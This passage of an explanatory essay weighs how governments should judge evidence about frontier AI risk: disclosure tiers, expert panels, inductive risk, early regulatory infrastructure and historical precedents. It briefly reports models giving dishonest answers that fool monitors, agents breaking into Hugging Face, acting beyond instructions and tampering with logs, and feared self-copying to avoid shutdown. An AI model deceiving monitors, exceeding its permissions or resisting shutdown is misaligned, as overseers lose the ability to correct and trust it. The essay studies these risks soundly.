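A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a model to misbehave. When these rates differ between two systems, the cause is often how researchers measured them rather than a better attack. DeepSeek's table has a similar problem when it compares a bare model with complete products.

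They also cite Alexander Panfilov and colleagues, who found that frontier models can give dishonest answers that fool every monitor the researchers tried that sees only the answers. A second laboratory using the same monitor would get the same misleading number. Publishing the method helps only if somebody examines it critically, which reviewers are trained to do and officials who read a summary usually are not.

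### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set rules for papers that make safety claims about frontier models. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2019, and other major conferences later adopted it. Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and assign the claim to one of three tiers.

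| Tier | When it applies | What authors disclose | What the claim can support | Invented example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion | Safety training raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | The full material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion | The model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 weapons-related prompts |
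| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never the case for a release | Ninety days of monitoring suggested no rise in incidents |

The restricted tier is a clever part of the design because authors may keep everything secret, but then they can't use the claim to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. At present, a company that withholds its evidence can state its conclusion just as strongly as one that publishes everything.

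The controlled tier would be harder to run well, as the paper's example suggests. An invented panel reviews the claim about 2,400 prompts and finds it "adequately supported", with three caveats. The AI model that scored the answers disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time on a sample of 200. The authors had not tested the model under review with the tools it would have as an agent, and nobody had checked whether it recognised the test.

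If the 8% disagreement rate held for the full set, the AI grader and the humans would disagree on about 190 answers. Whether a model crosses a weapons threshold could easily depend on far fewer answers than that, so "adequately supported" seems generous. The panel would publish its caveats with the paper, but many readers would probably read no further than the paper's "Confidentially Reviewed" label.

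The panel would also have little time. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a pilot of at most five papers per cycle, with 40 to 60 hours of work on each paper shared among five to seven people, or about six to twelve hours per person. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and still could not read every transcript. The proposal would also draw on government institutes and on groups such as METR, which already have more work than their staff can do.

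A company could avoid these rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories value the prestige of peer review, and that a laboratory unwilling to show its evidence even in confidence has revealed something about its claim. This answer is reasonable for research papers but weaker for the claims that accompany a new model, because a company can publish those in a system card on release day without a conference. The rules would apply to such claims mainly when a company wanted to cite a reviewed paper in support. NeurIPS would also certify only the status of the evidence in its papers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues say explicitly that it would not certify any model as safe.

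### Expert reports on unreviewed evidence

Governments mostly learn about this research from expert summaries. The countries at the Bletchley summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content.

A report limited to peer-reviewed work would leave out most of what anyone knows about current models, including AISI's hacking tests, METR's investigations and the companies' own system cards. An earlier edition accepted sources that had not been peer-reviewed, but looked for other signs of quality, such as a clear account of methods and limitations. The 2026 edition also separates well-documented harms from more speculative risks, so an official can give a preprint some weight without treating it as settled.

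The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, with 40 members who serve independently of any government, company or institution. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. According to the United Nations (2026), a comprehensive report will follow in 2027, with regular assessments and shorter briefs on particular topics. The briefs should help keep the panel's findings current, since an annual report on frontier models will be partly out of date when it appears.

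Panels like these can compare studies, notice when several rest on the same weak test, and tell officials where experts disagree. They can't recover what companies withhold. If a company describes its red-team exercise in one paragraph, a hundred experts can learn little more from it than one could. A synthesis also assesses other people's studies without repeating them, so the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, overstated the case at the launch when he called the report's findings about inequality "independently verified".

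Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. He is an obvious choice for both, as one of the best-known scientists in the field, but agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them.

### How far the analogy holds

In both peer review and outside evaluation, people who didn't do the work examine it before others rely on it, and they try to stay independent of those who did it. But an outside evaluator of a frontier model needs several things that a peer reviewer lacks.

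One limit of peer review is access. A reviewer can ask for data, but if the authors refuse, the editor can only reject the paper. Rejection hurts an academic who needs publications much more than a company that needs customers. METR is closer to a reviewer than to an inspector in this respect, because it still depends on invitations, even when its staff work inside the company. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, which no journal can do.

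Evaluators also have to test something that keeps changing. A company can retrain its model, give it new tools or alter its filters the day after a paper about it is accepted, and the paper won't reflect the change. Peer reviewers work mainly from the results the authors chose to report, but an evaluator with access to the live system can try new attacks, see whether anyone responds to an alert, and test it again after an update.

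The biggest difference is what happens after a bad result. Suppose *Nature*'s reviewers had discovered that R1 gave effective instructions for making a virus. They could have recommended rejection and warned DeepSeek, but the model had been public for months, and rejecting the paper would not have removed any copies. Even when reviewers see a model before its release, they have no power to delay it.

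One clear advantage of peer review is its openness. *Nature* published the review file with the R1 paper, and the later critic could question the paper in another journal. By contrast, OpenAI could remove most non-public information from METR's report on its agents.

Journals and conferences could probably contribute most by reviewing the tests that evaluators use, instead of each new model. Reviewers could check whether an AI grader scores answers accurately or whether a simulated network resembles a real one, and the answers don't depend on which company currently leads. An evaluator could then run a reviewed test on a new model within days. The tests would still need periodic review because they can become too easy, as AISI's hacking tasks did within months.

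## Why do some scientists want the infrastructure before harm is shown?

Some of the best-known AI researchers have asked governments to build regulatory infrastructure for catastrophes that nobody has observed, even though scientists usually withhold judgement on a finding until other experts have examined it. Their reasons concern how much proof a decision needs, who holds the evidence, how long institutions take to build, and whether anyone could repair the damage.

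### Two calls, in 2024 and 2026

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They wanted governments to prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize", because societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change and AI might not allow that long. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao), as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

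They wanted regulators to immediately require incident reports, registration of frontier models and protection for whistleblowers, and to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. They said governments should also build the capacity now to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, even if those powers aren't needed yet. They favoured rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A sceptic who expects slow progress would give up fairly little by accepting that design, because the strict rules would seldom apply.

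Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted to put the burden of proof on developers because tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability. Each developer would make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system keeps risk within limits the government has set.

The second call came in September 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what happens if AI systems take over the research that improves AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think this is uncertain but possible, and that it would happen too fast for normal policymaking, so "preparations must be made *in advance*". GovAI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, lists measures they want governments to consider, including auditors inside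 companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI systems do, a "speed limit" on growth in capabilities, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

The 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the three signed in a personal capacity. The rules they propose would bind their employers, which makes a selfish motive less obvious, though large companies can usually bear such rules more easily than small rivals.

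Seven people signed both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The signatories also do not represent the whole field. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, took no part in the 2026 paper.

Scientists can want governments to prepare early and still want strong evidence before strict rules, because a register of models commits a government to much less than a ban does. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both calls. She also signed a 2024 article, which Casper and colleagues criticise, that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

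### Proof for a journal and proof for a decision

The first argument comes from a debate in the philosophy of science that is older than modern AI.

1. Evidence never makes a scientific claim completely certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong.
2. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
3. A regulator's mistakes have different costs from a journal's.
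4. Therefore, the evidence for a risk can be too weak to publish as a finding and still strong enough to act on.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued for the first two premises in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone sensible would demand more evidence for the claim about the drug. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they have to decide how serious an error would be. Philosophers now call the chance of such an error "inductive risk".

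Juniper, the invented model whose safeguards failed in 6 of 40 attempts, shows how far the two standards can differ. Suppose a researcher wants to report that its true failure rate is above 10%. Many fields would accept that claim only if a model that fails exactly 10% of the time had less than a 5% chance of doing at least as badly as Juniper. The chance is about 21%, so the result falls short. At least eight of the 40 attacks would have had to succeed.

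But if Juniper's safeguards really fail 15% of the time, there is about a 76% chance that 40 attempts would produce fewer than eight successful attacks, and a regulator using the researcher's standard would miss the problem. That standard may be acceptable for a journal, because a false finding can mislead other researchers for years, whereas another team can still investigate a problem that one study missed. But a regulator who misses a dangerous model may not get another chance to catch it.

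Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should supply probabilities for hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever faces the consequences. One reason is that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A software company choosing an assistant and an official worried about bioweapons might both want to know Juniper's failure rate, but no single standard of proof would suit both.

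Rudner had anticipated a reply like this, and argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Many philosophers found this unconvincing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns how they have to communicate results. If a ministry wants every risk rated low, medium or high, for example, the adviser has to decide where "medium" begins.

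In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas found such judgements even earlier in the research, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. A scientist who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour will raise more false alarms, and one who counts none will miss more real dangers. Anyone who grades a model's answers about viruses makes similar choices about borderline cases, and those choices affect the probability before an official sees it.

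Jeffrey's division of labour still seems a good aim, as long as scientists say how they handled the doubtful cases. It doesn't support making governments wait for established findings, because an official who is given a probability can act on it even if it is fairly small. But this division limits what the scientists' calls can prove, because whether being unprepared would be worse than preparing too early depends partly on facts and partly on what people value. Winning a Turing Award doesn't give a scientist special authority on values. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues give no figures for how bad either outcome would be.

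### Evidence that stays inside companies

An official who wants a probability needs evidence to base it on, and much of that evidence belongs to the companies.

1. Some of the most important evidence about frontier AI exists only inside the companies that develop it.
2. Companies have reasons to withhold unfavourable evidence, or to avoid producing it.
3. A government that demands this evidence before it requires any disclosure may wait indefinitely.
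4. Therefore, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt rules that produce it.

Casper and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They identify six ways in which the existing evidence is biased.

The most direct reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers couldn't learn from the technical and management decisions behind the failure.

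Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, and check that it doesn't. Subtler prejudice in the words a model associates with that group can survive the same training, and researchers may not look for it. New kinds of failure leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

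The other three biases concern the researchers. Researchers come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Their values may also skew the work. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they stressed technical performance far more than users' rights or ethics. The industry also pays for much of the research, and most academic computer scientists in one study had received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

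These biases don't all make AI look safer than it is. Benefits can be hard to measure too, and a researcher who has built a career on warning about AI also has a stake in what the evidence shows. Selective disclosure and industry funding support the argument best, because the companies that influence the evidence are the ones new rules would affect.

Casper and colleagues also describe a legal incentive not to document dangers. Lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone who sues them. If nothing requires a company to document its risks, staying ignorant of them can cost it less. California's rule on internal use leaves some of this incentive in place because it covers only the assessments a company makes.

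They propose 15 objectives as a remedy. They describe nine as documentation requirements and two as ways to make sure the documents aren't perfunctory.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 1. A public institute that studies risks and evaluates models |
| Documentation | 2. Registration of models; 3. intended behaviour and basic facts; 4. internal risk assessments; 5. independent risk assessments; 6. plans to reduce risks; 7. monitoring after release; 8. security measures; 9. use of computing power; 10. shutdown procedures |
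| Accountability | 11. Full documents for the authorities and redacted ones for the public; 12. courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 14. protection for whistleblowers; 15. incident reports |

None of these requires a government to decide beforehand which risks are real. People worried about bias and people worried about bioweapons could use the same documents, and if the documents showed little danger, the case for stricter rules would weaken.

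By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives in February 2025, while the United States and Britain each met only the first. American states have since adopted several more of the objectives, including incident reporting. None of the seven jurisdictions in the study let courts compare developers' documents, though that might be one of the cheaper ways to discourage careless paperwork.

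Outsiders can't settle some questions without company data. Chan and colleagues give the example of whether AI research could keep accelerating. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover such internal uses or don't specify which figures to report.

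Companies sometimes release this evidence without being legally required to. Anthropic published its estimate that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI let METR study the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But the companies decided what to release. Other developers may define their figures differently or have none, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic is typical.

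Casper and colleagues anticipate the objection that 15 objectives would burden developers too heavily. They reply that paperwork is generally much less burdensome than limits on what a company can build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do the most demanding parts. This reply is persuasive for those three companies but less so for a newer one that has made no such promises.

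The other objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only by persuading decision-makers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This assumes officials use the information well. More detailed reports could have made the June 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 better informed, but they could also give an official with a grudge more to use against a company. Chan and colleagues want stronger powers, but worry that a badly designed power might let a government slow every company except its favourite.

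### How long it takes to build

Even a government that accepted all of this could not have the machinery working the next day.

1. Skilled testers, auditing standards and legal powers take months or years to establish.
2. Frontier models can change greatly in that time.
3. A dangerous change may come with little warning.
4. Therefore, a government that starts building only after serious harm may have nothing ready when it needs it.

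In Illinois, for example, the governor signed the state's law on July 6, 2026, but the first audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, almost 18 months later.

One measure of how much models change is the length of the tasks they can complete, counted by how long the tasks take a human expert. Chan and colleagues cite measurements by METR in which this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If it doubles every four months, it will increase about 23-fold in the 18 months between the signing and the first audits. If a model could do a one-day task when the governor signed, its successor could then do a task of 23 working days, or roughly a month's work. The increase would be about sixfold if the length doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every three.

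A 23-fold increase in task length suggests that auditors in 2028 will examine systems very different from those the legislators had in mind. The difference could be much larger or smaller, depending on a trend nobody controls. The increase doesn't imply 23 times the danger, because task length doesn't measure harm. A month of bookkeeping is a long task and almost harmless, while a model might reveal a dangerous detail about a virus in a few seconds.

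An intelligence explosion would leave even less time. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of its speed on research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which compares how quickly AI research has advanced with how much labour went into it. The estimate depends on *r*, the returns to research effort once AI systems do all the work. Better AI systems can do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1.

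Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Using averages from their data, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. If full automation began on the day a state passed a law like Illinois's, all nine doublings could happen before the first audit.

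This result depends on assumptions that may well be wrong. The calculation starts from complete automation, which hasn't happened, and ignores any shortage of computing power or data. The estimates of *r* have wide ranges, which include values below 1 in two of the three areas. Past progress came while companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Their calculation is a reason to take a short warning period seriously, but it isn't a forecast.

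Some infrastructure is also quick to build. California's reporting duties began about three months after the governor signed SB 53, while the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began about two years after the AI Act became law. So the argument mostly supports an early start on the slow parts, such as training auditors and giving agencies legal powers. A short form for incident reports could probably wait until officials know better what to ask.

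A government that builds infrastructure early may design it for the wrong models. Detailed tests written in 2026 could be useless by 2028. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears. That reduces the risk, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to activate a measure.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments often regulate by waiting for a mistake and then correcting it. That works badly when the mistake is permanent.

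1. Some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible.
2. A government can't correct an irreversible harm after it happens.
3. A government can repeal or loosen rules that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. Therefore, acting too early is the safer mistake.

Part of the first premise is already well established, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. That isn't a catastrophe in itself, but a dangerous ability discovered later would remain in circulation permanently. Deaths from an engineered virus would also be irreversible. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

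The most extreme case is an irreversible loss of control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues fear that autonomous systems might copy themselves across servers around the world, as computer worms do, to avoid being shut down. The evidence for this is much weaker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted outside their instructions, coordinated with each other and tried to tamper with records of their actions. That shows agents can get around containment, but these agents were still far from impossible to stop.

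The third premise is the most doubtful. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that early rules might become hard to change, and an agency with staff, a budget and an industry accustomed to it is usually hard to close. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Chan and colleagues expect that faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years. If a licensing rule delayed an effective treatment, repealing the rule would not bring back the patients who died in the meantime.

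This objection applies mainly to rules that can stop a model. A register or an incident report delays almost nothing, so a government can easily correct a mistaken one. But these measures also do the least to prevent irreversible harm, because an incident report may arrive after a model's weights are public. To prevent permanent harm, officials need tests before release and the power to act on the results. The measures that would help most in the worst cases are therefore also the most burdensome if the fear is mistaken.

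### When the cost is worth paying

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose the infrastructure costs 1 unit, and the catastrophe it guards against would cause a loss of 100 units. If the infrastructure would avert 30% of that loss, it would save 30 units in a catastrophe. Its expected savings would then exceed its cost if the chance of the catastrophe without it is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%.

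The general rule is to divide the cost by the loss averted:

break-even chance = cost ÷ (share averted × size of loss)

A 3.3% chance is far below proof. An official who put the risk at 5% would expect to save 1.5 units for every unit spent, while still thinking the catastrophe very unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Cost | Loss | Share averted | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
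| 1 | 100 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 30% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 30% | 0.03% |

The argument fails if the infrastructure averts 1% of the loss or less, because it would then not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain. An effect this small is a serious possibility. A register that no official uses averts nothing, and an audit that checks only whether a company followed its own weak framework may avert very little. A clean audit could even do harm if it led people to trust a dangerous model. Nobody has measured what share of the loss any of these measures would avert, so 30% could be far too high.

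Higher costs also weaken the case for early infrastructure. One unit might be realistic for registers, reports and a testing laboratory, but a licensing system that delayed useful products would cost much more. At 30 units, it would break even only if the catastrophe were certain. A low marginal risk weakens the case too, because the calculation should include only the chance of harm that wouldn't have happened anyway.

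The last row of the table shows a different weakness, which is that a large enough loss makes almost any chance of it justify the cost of prevention. Someone who counts human extinction as a loss of a billion units could use the same formula to defend a total ban on AI, or an equally expensive precaution against some other remote danger. When the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the imagined loss, the calculation adds little support beyond the original fear. The case is more convincing if it still holds with a moderate loss and a probability that informed people could plausibly defend.

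The formula also leaves out the value of what a government would learn. The government could reduce its spending if the first reports showed that the risk was tiny, or do more before a disaster if they showed it was growing. Infrastructure that produces evidence is therefore somewhat more valuable than it appears in the table.

The comparison so far has been with never building the infrastructure, but building it later is the more realistic alternative. Suppose the 1 unit is spread evenly over ten years, so that waiting two years saves 0.2 units. Starting now is worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe during the extra period of protection is above 0.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.7%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% over the whole decade could still prefer to wait if they expect nearly all of that risk to come in the later years.

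If the infrastructure takes 18 months to set up, a government that starts now will have it in month 18, and one that waits two years will have it in month 42. The decision should therefore depend on the risk between those months, not the risk over the next two years. Suppose the risk is 0.3% over the next two years but 1.5% between months 18 and 42, because models are improving. Starting now would then prevent an expected loss of 0.45 units, more than twice what the government would save by waiting. A comparison that used only the risk over the next two years would favor waiting.

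## What happened when scientists asked for early rules in other fields?

Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, but people now know how several older technologies turned out. Biologists asked for limits on recombinant DNA, and chemists warned about the gas in spray cans, before anyone had shown that either caused harm. In 1976 flu experts urged the American government to vaccinate everyone against an epidemic that never came. For each case, we can ask what people knew at the time, what governments set up, what later evidence showed, and whether anyone then changed the rules.

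### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were asking for the materials to do much the same.

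In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) in *Science*. The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

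They wrote that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that a pause would hold back some worthwhile research. Two of them, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique, so they were asking for limits on their own work. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

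In February 1975, 155 people met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organizers mostly invited people who were doing recombinant DNA research or thinking about it, and 21 of those present were journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. A large majority of the participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk.

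The conference's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore lab coats and didn't eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. For riskier work they also had to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The statement advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous germs. It recommended starting with the strictest protection and adjusting it as people learned more.

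NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's rules as the model for them. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its NIH grants, but they weren't a statute, and private companies could choose whether to comply.

Later evidence mostly went against the original fear. In 1977 a meeting of infection specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so random pieces of animal DNA would seldom work in bacteria. NIH loosened the guidelines substantially in January 1979 and several more times after that, until most routine experiments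 needed little more than good laboratory practice.

The precaution had drawbacks. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the guidelines required the strictest containment. The scientists' public warning also encouraged others to step in, including the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which voted for its own moratorium on the riskier work in July 1976.

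NIH could correct its overly strict guidelines on recombinant DNA fairly quickly because it controlled them and also funded research on the hazards. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none. A statute would probably have taken longer to loosen than the guidelines did.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, replaced refrigerants that could burn or poison people. They also worked well in spray cans, and Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts annual sales of CFC spray cans at 2.3 billion by 1968. In 1974 Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, predicted what would happen to the gas afterwards. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

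Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged and can react again, so a small amount of gas can destroy a lot of ozone. Less ozone lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland had worked this out from laboratory chemistry and calculations before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The bans were fairly cheap because manufacturers had other propellants. They did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and world production of CFCs rose again in the 1980s.

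Meanwhile the scientific estimates became less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. A government that followed the best available science would have had good grounds to relax its rules. In May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. The models had missed this because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds.

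In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They didn't yet have full proof that chlorine had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and American research planes were flying through it that month to find out. The treaty required regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals completely. They later moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

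Rowland (1996) reported in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* that some CFCs had already peaked in the atmosphere, but he expected large Antarctic ozone losses to continue until the middle of the 21st century. Slides from CHE (2013) cite a UN Environment Programme estimate that action since 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures come from models, because nobody can observe a world that kept using CFCs.

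The history of ozone regulation supports acting on theory alone less than its reputation suggests. Governments banned CFC spray cans because of a prediction, but they accepted the more expensive limits only after scientists had measured serious damage to the ozone layer. Even with those limits, the damage will last for decades, so waiting for the measurement also did harm.

### Tobacco

By 1950 the evidence against cigarettes was much stronger than anything Berg or Molina had. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who didn't. Only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, while 27 of the others were. American researchers published similar results that year.

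American tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised that the industry would pay for more research. One company described doubt as its product in a 1969 memo. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Cigarette packets carried a mild warning from 1966, 16 years after the first strong studies. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) general authority over tobacco until 2009.

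Casper and colleagues use histories like tobacco's to show how an industry can delay rules by demanding more proof. The tobacco case doesn't show that everyone who asks for more proof is acting in bad faith. It also isn't really a case of early rules, because smokers were already dying in large numbers and researchers could count the deaths, while people who fear an AI catastrophe have no such deaths to count.

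Opponents of the tobacco companies had plenty of information by the mid-1960s but still waited decades for strong rules. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats the agency's view that, across its case histories, lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than lack of trusted information. If that also holds for AI, registers and incident reports may change less than their supporters hope.

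### Swine flu and other false alarms

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. At the time, every new strain scientists knew of had led to a major epidemic. A panel of experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. Ford said he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it" and asked Congress for $135 million.

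The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that about 40 million people had been vaccinated before officials suspended the programme in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The estimated rate was one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. That implies 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, when fewer than 40 would have been normal. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

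The programme and the lawsuits together cost about $224 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the country $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could have averted half of a similar loss, the formula in the previous section implies that the programme would have broken even if the chance of an epidemic was about 11.5%, ignoring inflation and any injuries that compensation didn't cover. The experts may well have thought an epidemic more likely than that. Hansen and Tickner conclude that even with hindsight the decision wasn't obviously wrong.

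But Ford's advisers had a better option and barely considered it. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the epidemic showed signs of starting. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it would then take too long. His concern was reasonable, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone. Still, an unused stockpile would have cost money but made nobody ill. The choice between storing the vaccine and giving it to people is similar to the choice in AI between building an agency that could stop a model and actually stopping one.

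Hansen and Tickner found three other cases in which officials acted on a risk that turned out to be false or exaggerated.

| Case | What people knew | What officials did | What later evidence showed | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irradiated food, 1968 | Animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young | The FDA withdrew approval for irradiated bacon and stopped approving other foods | By 1981 the World Health Organization considered such food safe | The FDA approved irradiated spices in 1983, and other foods later |
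| Corn blight, 1971 | A plant disease had ruined much of the previous harvest | The Agriculture Department had farmers plant extra corn | The disease returned but did far less damage | None needed after the season ended |
| Saccharin, 1977 | The sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats | Congress required a warning label | The way it caused cancer in rats seems not to apply to people | Congress dropped the label in 2000 |

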